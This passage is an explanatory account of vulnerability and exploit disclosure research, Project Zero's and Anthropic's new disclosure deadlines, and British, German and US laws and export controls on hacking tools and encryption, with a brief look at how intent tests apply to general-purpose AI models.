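A honeypot is a machine that does no real work, so researchers can treat the traffic it receives as hostile. Arora and colleagues used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and counted how often the recorded traffic matched a known attack on each one. Some of the vulnerabilities became public between the first and last recordings, so the researchers could compare attacks on the same vulnerability before and after publication.

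After a flaw was published, attacks on it rose by 0.74 per machine per day, relative to flaws that were still secret. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. When the patch itself revealed a secret flaw, attacks rose by 0.25 a day, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

These numbers are all fairly uncertain. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. Nearly all of the 0.74 comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, and the standard error in each of those three is about as large as the estimate. In another of the paper's models, patching a known flaw is associated with more attacks instead of fewer.

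Two of their less prominent findings have held up well. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published if the maker released a patch at the same time, and 40 days after if there was no patch. They concluded that attackers were learning about flaws from the patches. Secrecy also protected users less than its supporters assumed. Of the 153 cases they recorded of attacks on a particular flaw in a particular period, 37 occurred before anyone had published the flaw.

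Arora and colleagues found no significant effect from public exploit code, but their study does little to vindicate Moore. Their model gave nearly every attacked flaw its own baseline, which left little variation for estimating the effect of code. They also counted written explanations as exploit code, and seven of the nine recording periods ended before Metasploit 1.0 came out.

### Alerts from 960 firms

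Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used a much larger dataset of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that researchers had published at once with flaws they had first reported to the software's maker or to security companies. Attacks on the flaws published at once began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms.

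The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, the two researchers suggest that these attacks ended sooner because defenders had put countermeasures in place and attackers had moved on to other flaws. They decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

This is the most favourable result for publishers in any of the large studies. The two policies may still do different amounts of damage. A firm that loses its customer records in the first week gets no benefit when the attacks stop early. Alerts also record attempts, most of which fail. Firms that pay for intrusion detection probably patch faster than others, so a shorter burst of attacks may suit them better than it suits a clinic with no security staff. Mitra and Ransbotham themselves warn that weaker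 and poorer groups may suffer more of the harm from disclosure.

### How much exploit code there is, and what comes after it

Most vulnerabilities have no public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) followed 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 (about 4%). The median time until an exploit was published was two days, but the mean was 91 because a minority took months or years.

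The security company Kenna and the research firm Cyentia combined exploit records with data on attacks and repairs. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), a press release about 473 exploited vulnerabilities, reported that attackers gained 47 days on average when exploit code came out before the patch. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, a later and longer analysis, covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It uses Kenna's repair records from nearly 500 organisations and attack detections from the security company Fortinet. It put the attackers' gain at 98 days, although the analysts warn against taking the exact figure seriously because it grows with the length of the period they examine.

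Kenna's analysts also checked whether early exploit code led to faster repairs and detection, as its publishers promise. Organisations took longer to repair flaws when exploit code came out before the patch, averaging 63 days, against 53 days when the patch came first. Detection signatures also tended to arrive later when the exploit preceded the patch. The analysts suspect that sudden publication disrupts the coordination through which software makers and security companies normally prepare.

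Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, at six times as many organisations. Kenna's percentages also allow a simpler comparison:

| | Share of all flaws | Share of all flaws, with attacks seen | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 6.5% | 1.3% | 20% |
| No public exploit code | 93.5% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

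Attackers were about eight times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code for it was public. But Kenna knew of no public code for nearly two-thirds of the flaws they used, so attackers had written their own or had not needed any.

Kenna sells a service that tells customers which flaws to fix first, using exploit code as one of its signals. Its conclusion that publishing exploits helps attackers more than defenders is good for that business. More importantly, the conclusion does not follow from the comparison.

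### Would attackers have come anyway?

Two hypothetical flaws show how exploit code and attacks can appear together even if criminals never read the code. One is in the clinics' booking program, which runs on thousands of public websites and will accept any file. The other is in a program for calibrating laboratory scales and can be exploited only by someone at the computer itself. Researchers will write an exploit for the first because it is important and fairly easy, and criminals will attack it for the same reasons. Hardly anyone in either group will bother with the second, so the flaw with exploit code will also be the one that is attacked.

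Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, here how attractive the flaw is, drives both things being compared. Householder and colleagues found that exploit writers heavily favour some types of flaw over others. The order of events can also mislead. Researchers sometimes write an exploit because attacks have already begun, and exploit code may come out before a patch because someone caught a criminal using it. The attacks would then look 98 days early even though publication had no effect.

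Kenna's analysts say they ruled out every other explanation for the shift. They tested whether early code led to faster repair, earlier detection or earlier attack, but none of those tests accounts for how attractive the flaw was to attackers. They repeated one comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the fifteenfold difference rose to nearly thirtyfold. The two groups in that comparison are more alike in what an attacker can achieve, but they may still differ in how many people run the software and how hard the exploit is to write.

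A better study would compare pairs of similar flaws, matched by type, how common the affected products are, and the quality of the patches, where only one flaw in each pair had public exploit code. Better still, researchers could randomly choose which exploits to hold back for a month. Arora and colleagues came closer than Kenna to a fair comparison by following individual flaws over time, but they could measure the effect of announcing a flaw much better than the effect of releasing code, which they could hardly measure at all.

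Some of the effect is surely real. In the React2Shell case, attackers ran the published proof of concept. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes honeypots that recorded attacks on a Fortinet product within six days of the release of exploit code. The true increase is probably well below fifteenfold but still large enough to reject the claim that publishing exploits did no harm. Whether defenders gained more than attackers remains open, partly because none of these datasets includes the break-ins that testers prevented by finding weaknesses first with Metasploit.

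### Less time to patch

In 2014, defenders typically had less than eight days to patch a flaw before attacks began, according to a study of 188 exploited flaws by the data company Recorded Future (Lemos, 2014, *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*). With React2Shell in December 2025, they had hours. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), which announced new rules for Project Zero, called it a reasonable though imperfect assumption that attackers now need no time to turn a patch into an exploit. AI models have made it much quicker to work out a flaw from its patch.

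These are three different kinds of evidence and do not form a single series. The eight-day figure covers a group of flaws that attackers are known to have used, React2Shell was an unusually serious case, and Silvanovich is recommending an assumption for planning. Even the regular statistics may date the first attack long after it happened, because the security company VulnCheck calculates its 2026 timelines from the date when evidence of exploitation first became public. Researchers including McDaniel avoided this problem by recording attack traffic directly on a network of internet sensors, but two years of recording gave them timelines for only 63 threats.

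Withholding a proof of concept after a patch protects users less than it used to, and the old finding about patches helps to explain why. In 2003 a patch seems to have brought the first attack forward from 40 days to 16. In the equation, a patch has always lowered C for anyone skilled enough to reverse-engineer it. AI models lower C for nearly everyone else, whether or not a researcher publishes an exploit.

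### Project Zero's new deadlines

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is now the usual practice among professional researchers, and Project Zero's rules have been an influential model. From 2021 it followed a "90+30" policy. A maker had 90 days to produce a patch, and if it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install the patch. Kenna's analysts praised the extra month at the time and hoped other researchers would copy it.

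On 13 November 2026 Project Zero abolished it. Under the new policy, "Full X", the team publishes a fixed number of days after reporting the flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The number is 90 at first, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The effect depends on how quickly the maker works, as the two examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy* show when one applies the new deadlines to them:

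| Maker releases patch | Details public under 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

The first stage gives the faster maker 13 more days of secrecy than before, unless that maker asks for earlier publication. Under Full 30, Project Zero would publish the details before either maker's patch was ready, though it hopes makers will have become much faster by then.

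Silvanovich gives several reasons. The 30 days after a patch created a false sense of secrecy, because attackers could already read the patch. Someone else is also now more likely to find the same flaw with an AI model before a patch exists. And Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with the maker over whether each one is fixed. It will still make exceptions for flaws already under attack or public, and occasionally for hardware, which takes longer to repair.

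Project Zero consulted the makers that receive most of its reports, and they raised three objections. A sudden change would expose flaws they could not fix in time. They might also neglect worse flaws reported by other people to meet Project Zero's dates. And some makers might stop trying if they saw that they could not meet the deadline. Project Zero chose the gradual schedule in response. Silvanovich accepts that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit, although it is shrinking.

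Three days later Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for flaws that the company reports, cutting its 90-day window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 days for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) gives 2027 as the starting date. Silvanovich rejects deadlines based on severity because a flaw's severity affects the damage it can do but not the chance that an attacker will find it. Anthropic's distinction makes sense if the aim is to get the most damaging flaws fixed first, but a single deadline is easier to automate.

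Both policies put pressure on makers, but customers must install the patches, and their speed varies enormously. In Kenna's data, organisations closed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days, helped by automatic updates. For Linux and SAP products, it took about 900 days. A 30-day deadline could work tolerably for a web browser that updates itself and badly for the clinics' booking program. Silvanovich therefore urges makers to prepare protections other than patches, such as temporarily disabling the faulty part of a program. The booking program's maker could turn off document uploads, and patients would bring their referral letters on paper until the patch was ready.

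## Laws against hacking tools in Britain, Germany and the United States

When HD Moore released Metasploit in 2003, about 30 countries had already promised to outlaw some hacking tools. They had signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty, in November 2001. Britain, Germany and the United States were among them, but their laws differ. Britain's law can apply to someone who supplies an ordinary security tool, Germany's depends on the program's purpose, and the United States has no general ban.

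### What the treaty asks for

Article 6 of the convention requires countries to punish people who make, sell, distribute or obtain programs designed or adapted "primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data and systems. It treats passwords and access codes in a similar way. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says that criminals' need for tools could create a black market, so the law should stop the trade before anyone uses the tools to commit a crime. It cites a 1929 treaty against counterfeiting money as a model.

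Unlike a counterfeiter's printing plate, many hacking tools have plenty of honest uses, and the drafters argued at length about which tools to cover. They considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on the accused person's intent alone. They compromised on tools made "primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude dual-use tools in most cases.

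The accused must also intend that someone use the tool for one of the listed crimes, and Article 6 exempts tools for authorised testing or protection. It therefore does not cover a tester who writes an exploit for the clinics' booking program at its maker's request. Countries may opt out of most of the article, but they must all punish the sale and distribution of passwords. When the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it opted out for tools that damage data or disrupt systems.

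### Britain: "believing that it is likely to be used"

Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main hacking law, in 2006, and it took effect in England and Wales in October 2008. The current text, in *Computer misuse offences*, creates three offences, each with a maximum of two years in prison:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool, intending that someone use it for a computer crime;
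- supplying or offering a tool, believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime;
- obtaining a tool, either to commit such a crime or to pass it on for one.

The British law covers any "article" used for hacking, including any program or data in electronic form, so the text of an exploit counts. The original wording, in *Part 5 Miscellaneous* of the Police and Justice Act 2006, did not cover people who obtained a tool for their own use, but Parliament extended the offence to them in 2015.

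Section 3A applies to any article, whatever its design, so it lacks the treaty's main protection for dual-use tools. Prosecutors must still prove that someone who writes or obtains a tool had a criminal aim, but they can convict a supplier by proving only that the supplier believed others were likely to use the tool to commit a crime.

It is unclear whether that belief has to be about each copy of a program or the program as a whole. Suppose a researcher puts a new scanner online, 10,000 people download it, and 2% of them, or 200 people, use it to break into computers. Any one copy is unlikely to be used in a crime, but the program as a whole is almost certain to be. The researcher is innocent if the belief has to be about each copy, but if it has to be about the program, almost everyone who publishes a popular security tool and knows who downloads it is guilty. While the bill was in Parliament,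 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, suggested a 50% test for "likely", which would help the researcher only if it applied to each copy.

On the last day of 2007, prosecutors received guidance that listed five questions and did not mention 50%. The questions are still in the current version, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*. Did the developer make the tool deliberately and solely for computer crime? Is it on wide commercial sale through legitimate channels? Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes? Does it have a large installed base? How does its use in the crime compare with its original purpose?

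Prosecutors should also consider whether the supplier gave any thought to who would use the tool. The guidance contrasts sending it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. Suspecting that someone will misuse a tool does not count as believing that they will. Possessing such a tool is not an offence in itself.

Nmap would do well on most of these questions, but a free tool released last week would do badly because it has few users and isn't sold. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, complained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* that prosecutors seemed to think software was generally sold. One of his readers applied the questions to the health service's new computer system, which was not yet widely used, and concluded that it was a hacking tool. Struan Robertson, a lawyer quoted by the Computer Crime Research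 Center, was more reassured because, under the guidance, prosecutors were to look for criminal intent in dual-use cases. But the guidance only affects whom prosecutors charge, and a court could read the statute differently.

### Germany: the purpose of a program

Section 202c of the German criminal code took effect in August 2007. It punishes making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit the crime of spying on or intercepting data, if done in preparation for that crime. Parliament raised the maximum sentence from one year to two in 2015.

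The German text also omits "primarily", and a program's purpose is hard to identify when people use it for different things. If "purpose" meant anything a person could do with a program, section 202c would cover nmap. Legislators said during the debates that they did not want to punish dual-use tools, but security researchers wanted that written into the law.

Three people challenged section 202c before the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a penetration testing company, a computer science professor who gave students security tools, and an ordinary computer user. On 18 May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints. A person can challenge a criminal statute there only if it directly affects them, and the court found that section 202c, properly read, did not put the three at risk of prosecution.

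The court read "purpose" to require that someone developed or altered the program intending it for these crimes, and that this intention is outwardly visible. It could be visible in the program's design, or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. A program that is merely suitable for crime does not qualify, so the section does not cover ordinary dual-use tools.

The testing company also used malicious programs that criminals had written and circulated online. These might well have a criminal purpose as the court defined it. But the section also requires that the accused be preparing a crime, and a tester who attacks a client's system with permission is not. The company could therefore use both kinds of program.

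A refusal to hear a complaint does not formally bind Germany's criminal courts, but it gives defence lawyers a strong argument. Under this reading, the German ban is close to Article 6. A German professor can put nmap on a public website without estimating what share of visitors are criminals, while a British professor has to rely on prosecutors to use good judgment.

### Prosecutions and withdrawn tools

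Some developers gave up projects or removed tools before the courts had ruled. In 2007 Michael Rossberg, the German author of KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, gave up the project because of section 202c, and people abroad took it over. Stefan Esser, a German researcher, removed exploits for flaws in the programming language PHP from his website. Fyodor reports in Nmap's handbook that the German and British laws led some authors to shut down their projects or move them to other countries. He thought nmap was too popular to be in danger, but that the laws were discouraging work on smaller tools and exploit frameworks. One of Clayton's readers said that his organisation had taken its downloads page offline and would probably not restore it until a court or the authorities clarified the law.

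Other Germans tried to provoke a test case. The website TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the government's information security office for helping people obtain John the Ripper, a program that guesses passwords. The editor of the computer magazine iX reported himself to the police for distributing security tools on a disc. Prosecutors declined to take up either case.

The best-known British cases involve people who meant to commit crimes or help others commit them. The Crown Prosecution Service cites Lewys Martin, who attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent police. He pleaded guilty to a section 3A offence and several others, and was sentenced to two years. Another defendant, Mudd, was 16 to 18 when he wrote a program for overwhelming websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others. It launched 1.7 million attacks, and the appeal court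 set his sentence at 21 months. In 2018 a court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years for running a service that let criminals check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. Security companies offer similar checks, but Esteves advertised his on a hackers' forum and also sold software for disguising malware.

None of these men resembles the researcher with a new scanner. The British and German laws evidently deterred some lawful work, especially before anyone had interpreted them, but nobody knows how much, because authors who decide not to release a tool seldom announce it. There is no good evidence on whether the laws made it harder for criminals to get tools. The two most prominent tools, nmap and Metasploit, remained freely available, and a ban in Britain or Germany could hardly have kept them from anyone, since they were on servers in other countries.

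### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now complain more about the ban on unauthorised access than about the ban on tools. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a freelance programmer €3,000 for opening a company's database with a password he had found in its software. He had come across the personal data of about 700,000 online shoppers and reported the flaw. In February 2026 Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told MPs that British law criminalises unauthorised access even when its purpose is defensive, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026). CyberUp is an industry group that wants a legal defence for researchers.

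Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised such a defence in December 2025 for people who "meet certain safeguards", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister*. In February an MP proposed adding one to a cybersecurity bill, but withdrew the proposal after another minister assured the bill's committee that the government had only to decide how to reform the act. In May the government said in the King's Speech, which lists its planned laws, that the reform would be part of a future National Security Bill. Members of the House of Lords were still waiting for that bill in the summer.

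In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people who had seen the plans said the defence would apply only to prosecutions for scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 security workers. Researchers would also have to do the work themselves and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.

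Suppose one of the 300 scans a clinic's website and sees that it runs a version of the booking program with the upload flaw. The researcher could report the version number but could not upload a harmless file to check that the flaw is real. If the clinic has turned uploads off, the report is a false alarm. System owners routinely ask for proof before they act, so industry critics told The Record that such reports would be nearly worthless. The proposed defence also covers only scanning, so it would not help a tool's author accused of supplying a scanner. The Home Office replied that the bill would balance research against national security and that it was still refining its proposal.

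The same reform would also restrict people, through Cybercrime Risk Orders. Authorities could impose conditions on someone they suspect of computer crime, even before they have enough evidence to prosecute, and anyone who broke them could go to prison. In *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026), Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency says such an order might have let police arrest Owen Flowers sooner. Flowers, who was 17 when police arrested him over the 2024 attack on Transport for London, breached his bail twice during the investigation. Adam Pilton, a security consultant, doubts that the orders would work, because the people subject to them would be skilled enough to hide their activity from most officers.

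Germany came close to a broader defence. In November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft law that would have made access lawful if a researcher meant to find a flaw, intended to report it to someone who could deal with it, and went no further than necessary. It required no accreditation. It would also have narrowed section 202c indirectly, because that section punishes preparing a crime and the access covered by the draft would no longer have been one. The government collapsed within days and the draft lapsed, but the coalition that took office in 2025 also promised legal certainty for security research.

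### The United States and the case of NanoCore

American law has no general equivalent of section 3A or section 202c. Congress has banned some narrow kinds of tool, such as devices useful mainly for secret eavesdropping, and has also banned trafficking in passwords. Otherwise, a prosecutor has to connect a hacking tool's developer to other people's crimes, usually by proving that the developer conspired with them or aided them. Knowing that some buyers are criminals is not normally enough, because the seller must also want to help them.

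Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, and sold it for $25. Companies routinely use such programs to fix employees' machines. NanoCore could also record keystrokes, collect saved passwords and switch on the webcam, and criminals used it to spy on people around the world. The FBI searched Huddleston's home in 2016, although nobody accused him of breaking into a computer himself.

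Huddleston told the Daily Beast that he had written NanoCore as a cheap tool for school administrators, technical support companies and parents. But he sold it on Hack Forums, a website where many users openly discussed breaking into other people's computers. He also ran Net Seal, a licensing service that let software authors control who could use their products. One customer, a student named Zachary Shames, sold a program for secretly recording keystrokes. According to the Justice Department, Net Seal helped Shames supply the program to 3,000 people, who used it to infect 16,000 computers.

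Huddleston had used Net Seal to disable copies of NanoCore when he caught buyers discussing crimes. He saw this as proof of good faith, but it also showed that he knew what some of his customers were doing. In July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had meant to help buyers who wanted NanoCore for crime. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

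Because Huddleston pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether selling a dual-use program on a criminal forum is enough to prove intent, but the case does show that prosecutors look for this kind of evidence. Moore also gave Metasploit to people he could not identify, some of them criminals, but he presented it to professional testers and explained in public what it was for. The German court's remark about advertising would have led to much the same distinction.

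Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge security researchers who test systems without permission but in good faith. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* points out that these researchers can still be charged under state laws and sued by companies.

### The ban on tools that break copy protection

Copyright law is the main exception to America's tolerance of hacking tools. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, bans bypassing the technical locks on films, music, software and other copyrighted works. It also bans supplying tools for the purpose. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

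1. its maker designed it primarily to get around such a lock;
2. it has only limited commercial significance apart from that;
3. the supplier markets it, or knowingly helps someone else market it, for getting around a lock.

A supplier can therefore break the law without wanting anyone to infringe copyright.

Eight film studios used the ban to sue Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, in *Universal v. Corley*. In November 1999 Corley had posted DeCSS on the magazine's website. The program, which the Norwegian teenager Jon Johansen had written with others, removed the encryption from DVDs. It let people copy films, and its defenders said it was also a step towards playing DVDs on Linux computers, which had no approved player. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered Corley to take DeCSS down and to stop knowingly linking to other sites that offered it.

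Corley argued on appeal that a program is a form of writing and that the order violated his freedom of speech. In November 2001 the appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld the order. It compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and reasoned that Congress was regulating what the program did when run, and that the government has more freedom to regulate a program's function than the ideas it expresses. In *Bernstein*, an earlier case about publishing encryption code, courts had ruled for the programmer.

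The order did not keep DeCSS out of people's hands. People copied it to other websites and printed the code on T-shirts, and a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003. VLC, a free media player from France, can still play encrypted DVDs. However, the order probably did keep large American companies from selling DVD copiers.

The ban also affected researchers who weren't trying to copy films. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on defeating music watermarks after the recording industry warned them of legal action. They presented it a few months later, after filing a lawsuit.

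Section 1201 has exceptions for research. One lets people test a computer's security with its owner's permission and make tools solely for that purpose. Another covers encryption research. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions, and since 2015 these have included good-faith security research on devices that the researcher lawfully acquired. But a temporary exemption covers only breaking a lock, not sharing the tools to do it, so a researcher may be allowed to examine a voting machine and still have no right to give a colleague the program used to do so. In 2024 the Librarian rejected an exemption for testing generative AI models for bias and similar faults, because the main obstacles were the companies' account rules, not the locks that section 1201 protects.

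### Can tests of intent fit a general-purpose AI model?

A model such as Mythos Preview can write an exploit for a penetration tester or for a thief, and its maker did not design it specifically for either. Most of these laws would therefore leave its release alone:

| Law | When supplying a tool is illegal | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Its maker designed it primarily for computer crime, and the supplier intends such a crime | Not covered |
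| Section 3A, intent offence | The supplier intends a computer crime | Covered only if the supplier has that aim |
| Section 3A, belief offence | The supplier believes a computer crime is likely | Unclear |
| Section 202c | Someone made or altered it for data spying, and the supplier is preparing that crime | Not covered unless someone alters it |
| US aiding and abetting | The supplier wants to help a crime that someone commits | Covered only if the supplier has that aim |
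| DMCA section 1201 | It meets any of the three tests on copy protection | Not covered unless the supplier markets it for that use |

A person who retrains an open-weight model for crime and advertises it to criminals is in a position much closer to Huddleston's. So is a user who has a model write an exploit to rob someone. Section 3A already covers making a tool with that intention, whether or not an AI model writes the code.

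Britain's belief offence is harder to apply. AI companies know that some customers will try to commit crimes with their models, just as Fyodor knows that some people will try to with nmap. The prosecutors' five questions happen to favour large AI companies, whose products are sold commercially and have millions of legitimate users. A small laboratory that gives away an open-weight model specialised in finding flaws would do worse, for the same reasons as the researcher with the new scanner.

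A closed model also makes it harder to determine what the supplier believed. Fyodor never sees what people do with nmap, but an AI company can examine each request. Suppose a filter rates a request as 90% likely to be criminal and the model still answers it with an exploit. The company has supplied the exploit, but no employee read the request or formed a belief about it. Parliament wrote section 3A for people who hand programs to other people, and the reported plans for reform do not address this problem. According to The Record, they also do not settle whether an accredited researcher who uses an AI agent has carried out a test "personally".

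Laws based on intent also work slowly, and they depend on evidence from outside the tool. Prosecutors inferred Huddleston's intent after the damage was done, from his choice of forum, his customers and his dealings with Shames. An AI company that has to decide within seconds whether its model should write a port scanner often has only the user's words as evidence of intent.

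## Export controls on encryption and intrusion software

Criminal laws punish people after they have supplied or used a hacking tool. Under export controls, an exporter needs a government's permission before sending a controlled product abroad, and the government can refuse without accusing anyone of a crime.

*Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015), a guide by Metasploit's owner, Rapid7, explains that under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export". Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreigners for this purpose. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also applied to foreigners inside the country.

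### Encryption as a munition

For much of the twentieth century, armies, diplomats and spies were the main users of strong encryption. The US government relied on reading other countries' messages and did not want American companies selling them better codes. It therefore put encryption on its munitions list, along with tanks and missiles, and the State Department decided who could export it.

In the 1990s people began to shop and bank online, and they needed encryption. American software companies could usually get permission to export only weak encryption, with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Netscape, which made the most popular web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the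 weaker version in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper about how it worked. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in his favour. The judges held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. They also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no quick way to appeal. The court later withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* left no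 binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said he would need a licence to export the same code electronically. In April 2000 another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful, because the rules had since changed. A year later, the judges in the DeCSS case accepted the same principle but still upheld an order against the program.

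The government relaxed its controls partly because of the lawsuits, but there were other reasons. Online trade could not grow safely without strong encryption, foreign companies were already selling it, and American companies complained that they were losing customers. In 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. From January 2000, companies could export consumer products with keys of any length to non-government customers after a single review. Anyone could put encryption source code online after notifying the government.

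The weak export keys put Americans as well as foreigners at risk long after the rules had changed. In March 2015, researchers showed that an attacker who controlled part of a network could trick many browsers and websites into using these keys, because programmers had never removed the option.

Joshua Saxe begins his historical argument with encryption, and this part is strong. Export controls weakened ordinary people's security, while determined foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. But encryption is less like Metasploit than Saxe's list suggests, because it can help a criminal hide messages but not break into a stranger's computer.

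### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its lists have legal force in a member state only once that state writes them into its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers to the lists. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute, non-governmental organisations had raised concerns that repressive governments were using such tools to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters.

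A program is "intrusion software" if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protections of a computer or phone.
2. It extracts or changes data, or it makes another program depart from its normal course and carry out instructions from outside.

The control applies to systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the know-how for developing intrusion software. It does not apply to intrusion software itself.

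Suppose someone exploits the clinic's upload flaw with a program disguised to get past the server's antivirus software and copy the patient records. That program is intrusion software, and the attacker could send it abroad without a licence. The licence requirement applies to the console that builds the program, uploads it and sends it commands. Companies that sell spyware to secret police forces sell such consoles, and so do companies that supply penetration testers. The definition covers both products because it describes what they do, which is much the same.

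The Wassenaar lists also exclude software in the public domain, which includes nmap and the free Metasploit Framework because anyone may download and share them. The exclusion protects open research, but it also means a company that charges for a tool and checks its customers may need a licence, while a programmer who gives a similar tool to everyone, including the secret police, does not.

The control was in force in Europe by the start of 2015, but it did not immediately stop the companies that had prompted it. That year Italy gave Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, an export licence covering many countries. Italy revoked the licence in 2016, after an intruder published internal emails showing that the company's customers included Sudan and Ethiopia.

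### The American proposal of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, published the department's version on 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau said the new category included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, as well as proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

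Applicants would have had to explain what their product could do and, if asked, hand over parts of its source code. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for a product that supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine. It promised favourable treatment for exports to US companies and their subsidiaries, except those in embargoed countries or in others of national security concern, such as China and Russia. It promised the same for commercial partners in closely allied countries and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The bureau estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to fill in, but acknowledged that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses.

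Companies were more worried about how often they would have to apply. Metasploit Pro and similar products contain encryption, and exceptions to the encryption rules already let companies move them around fairly freely. The proposal would have removed those exceptions. Rapid7 gave some examples of what would then require a licence:

- A penetration tester flies to a client abroad with the software on a laptop.
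- An American company sends a testing product to its own overseas office.
- An employee in the United States who is a foreign citizen gets access to the controlled software.

Rapid7 also feared that officials would usually refuse licences for Metasploit, because a product that can run any exploit can run a zero-day exploit.

Researchers were mainly concerned about private conversations. Officials said that researchers could publish their exploits, since the rules do not cover published information. Rapid7 answered that this was not entirely true, because most exploits use encryption and had to meet the encryption rules as well. More importantly, publishing immediately did not help researchers who practised coordinated disclosure. An American who found the upload flaw could have published the method for exploiting it without a licence, but might have needed one to explain the method privately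 to a booking-software maker in Germany.

Open-source developers had a similar problem. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity sold a commercial rival to Metasploit, pointed out that the exemption for Metasploit's free version covered only the finished product. In *More Wassenaar, Sorry* (2015), he wrote that anyone building a new Metasploit module starts with a private copy, and that officials were relying on the developer's intent to publish it.

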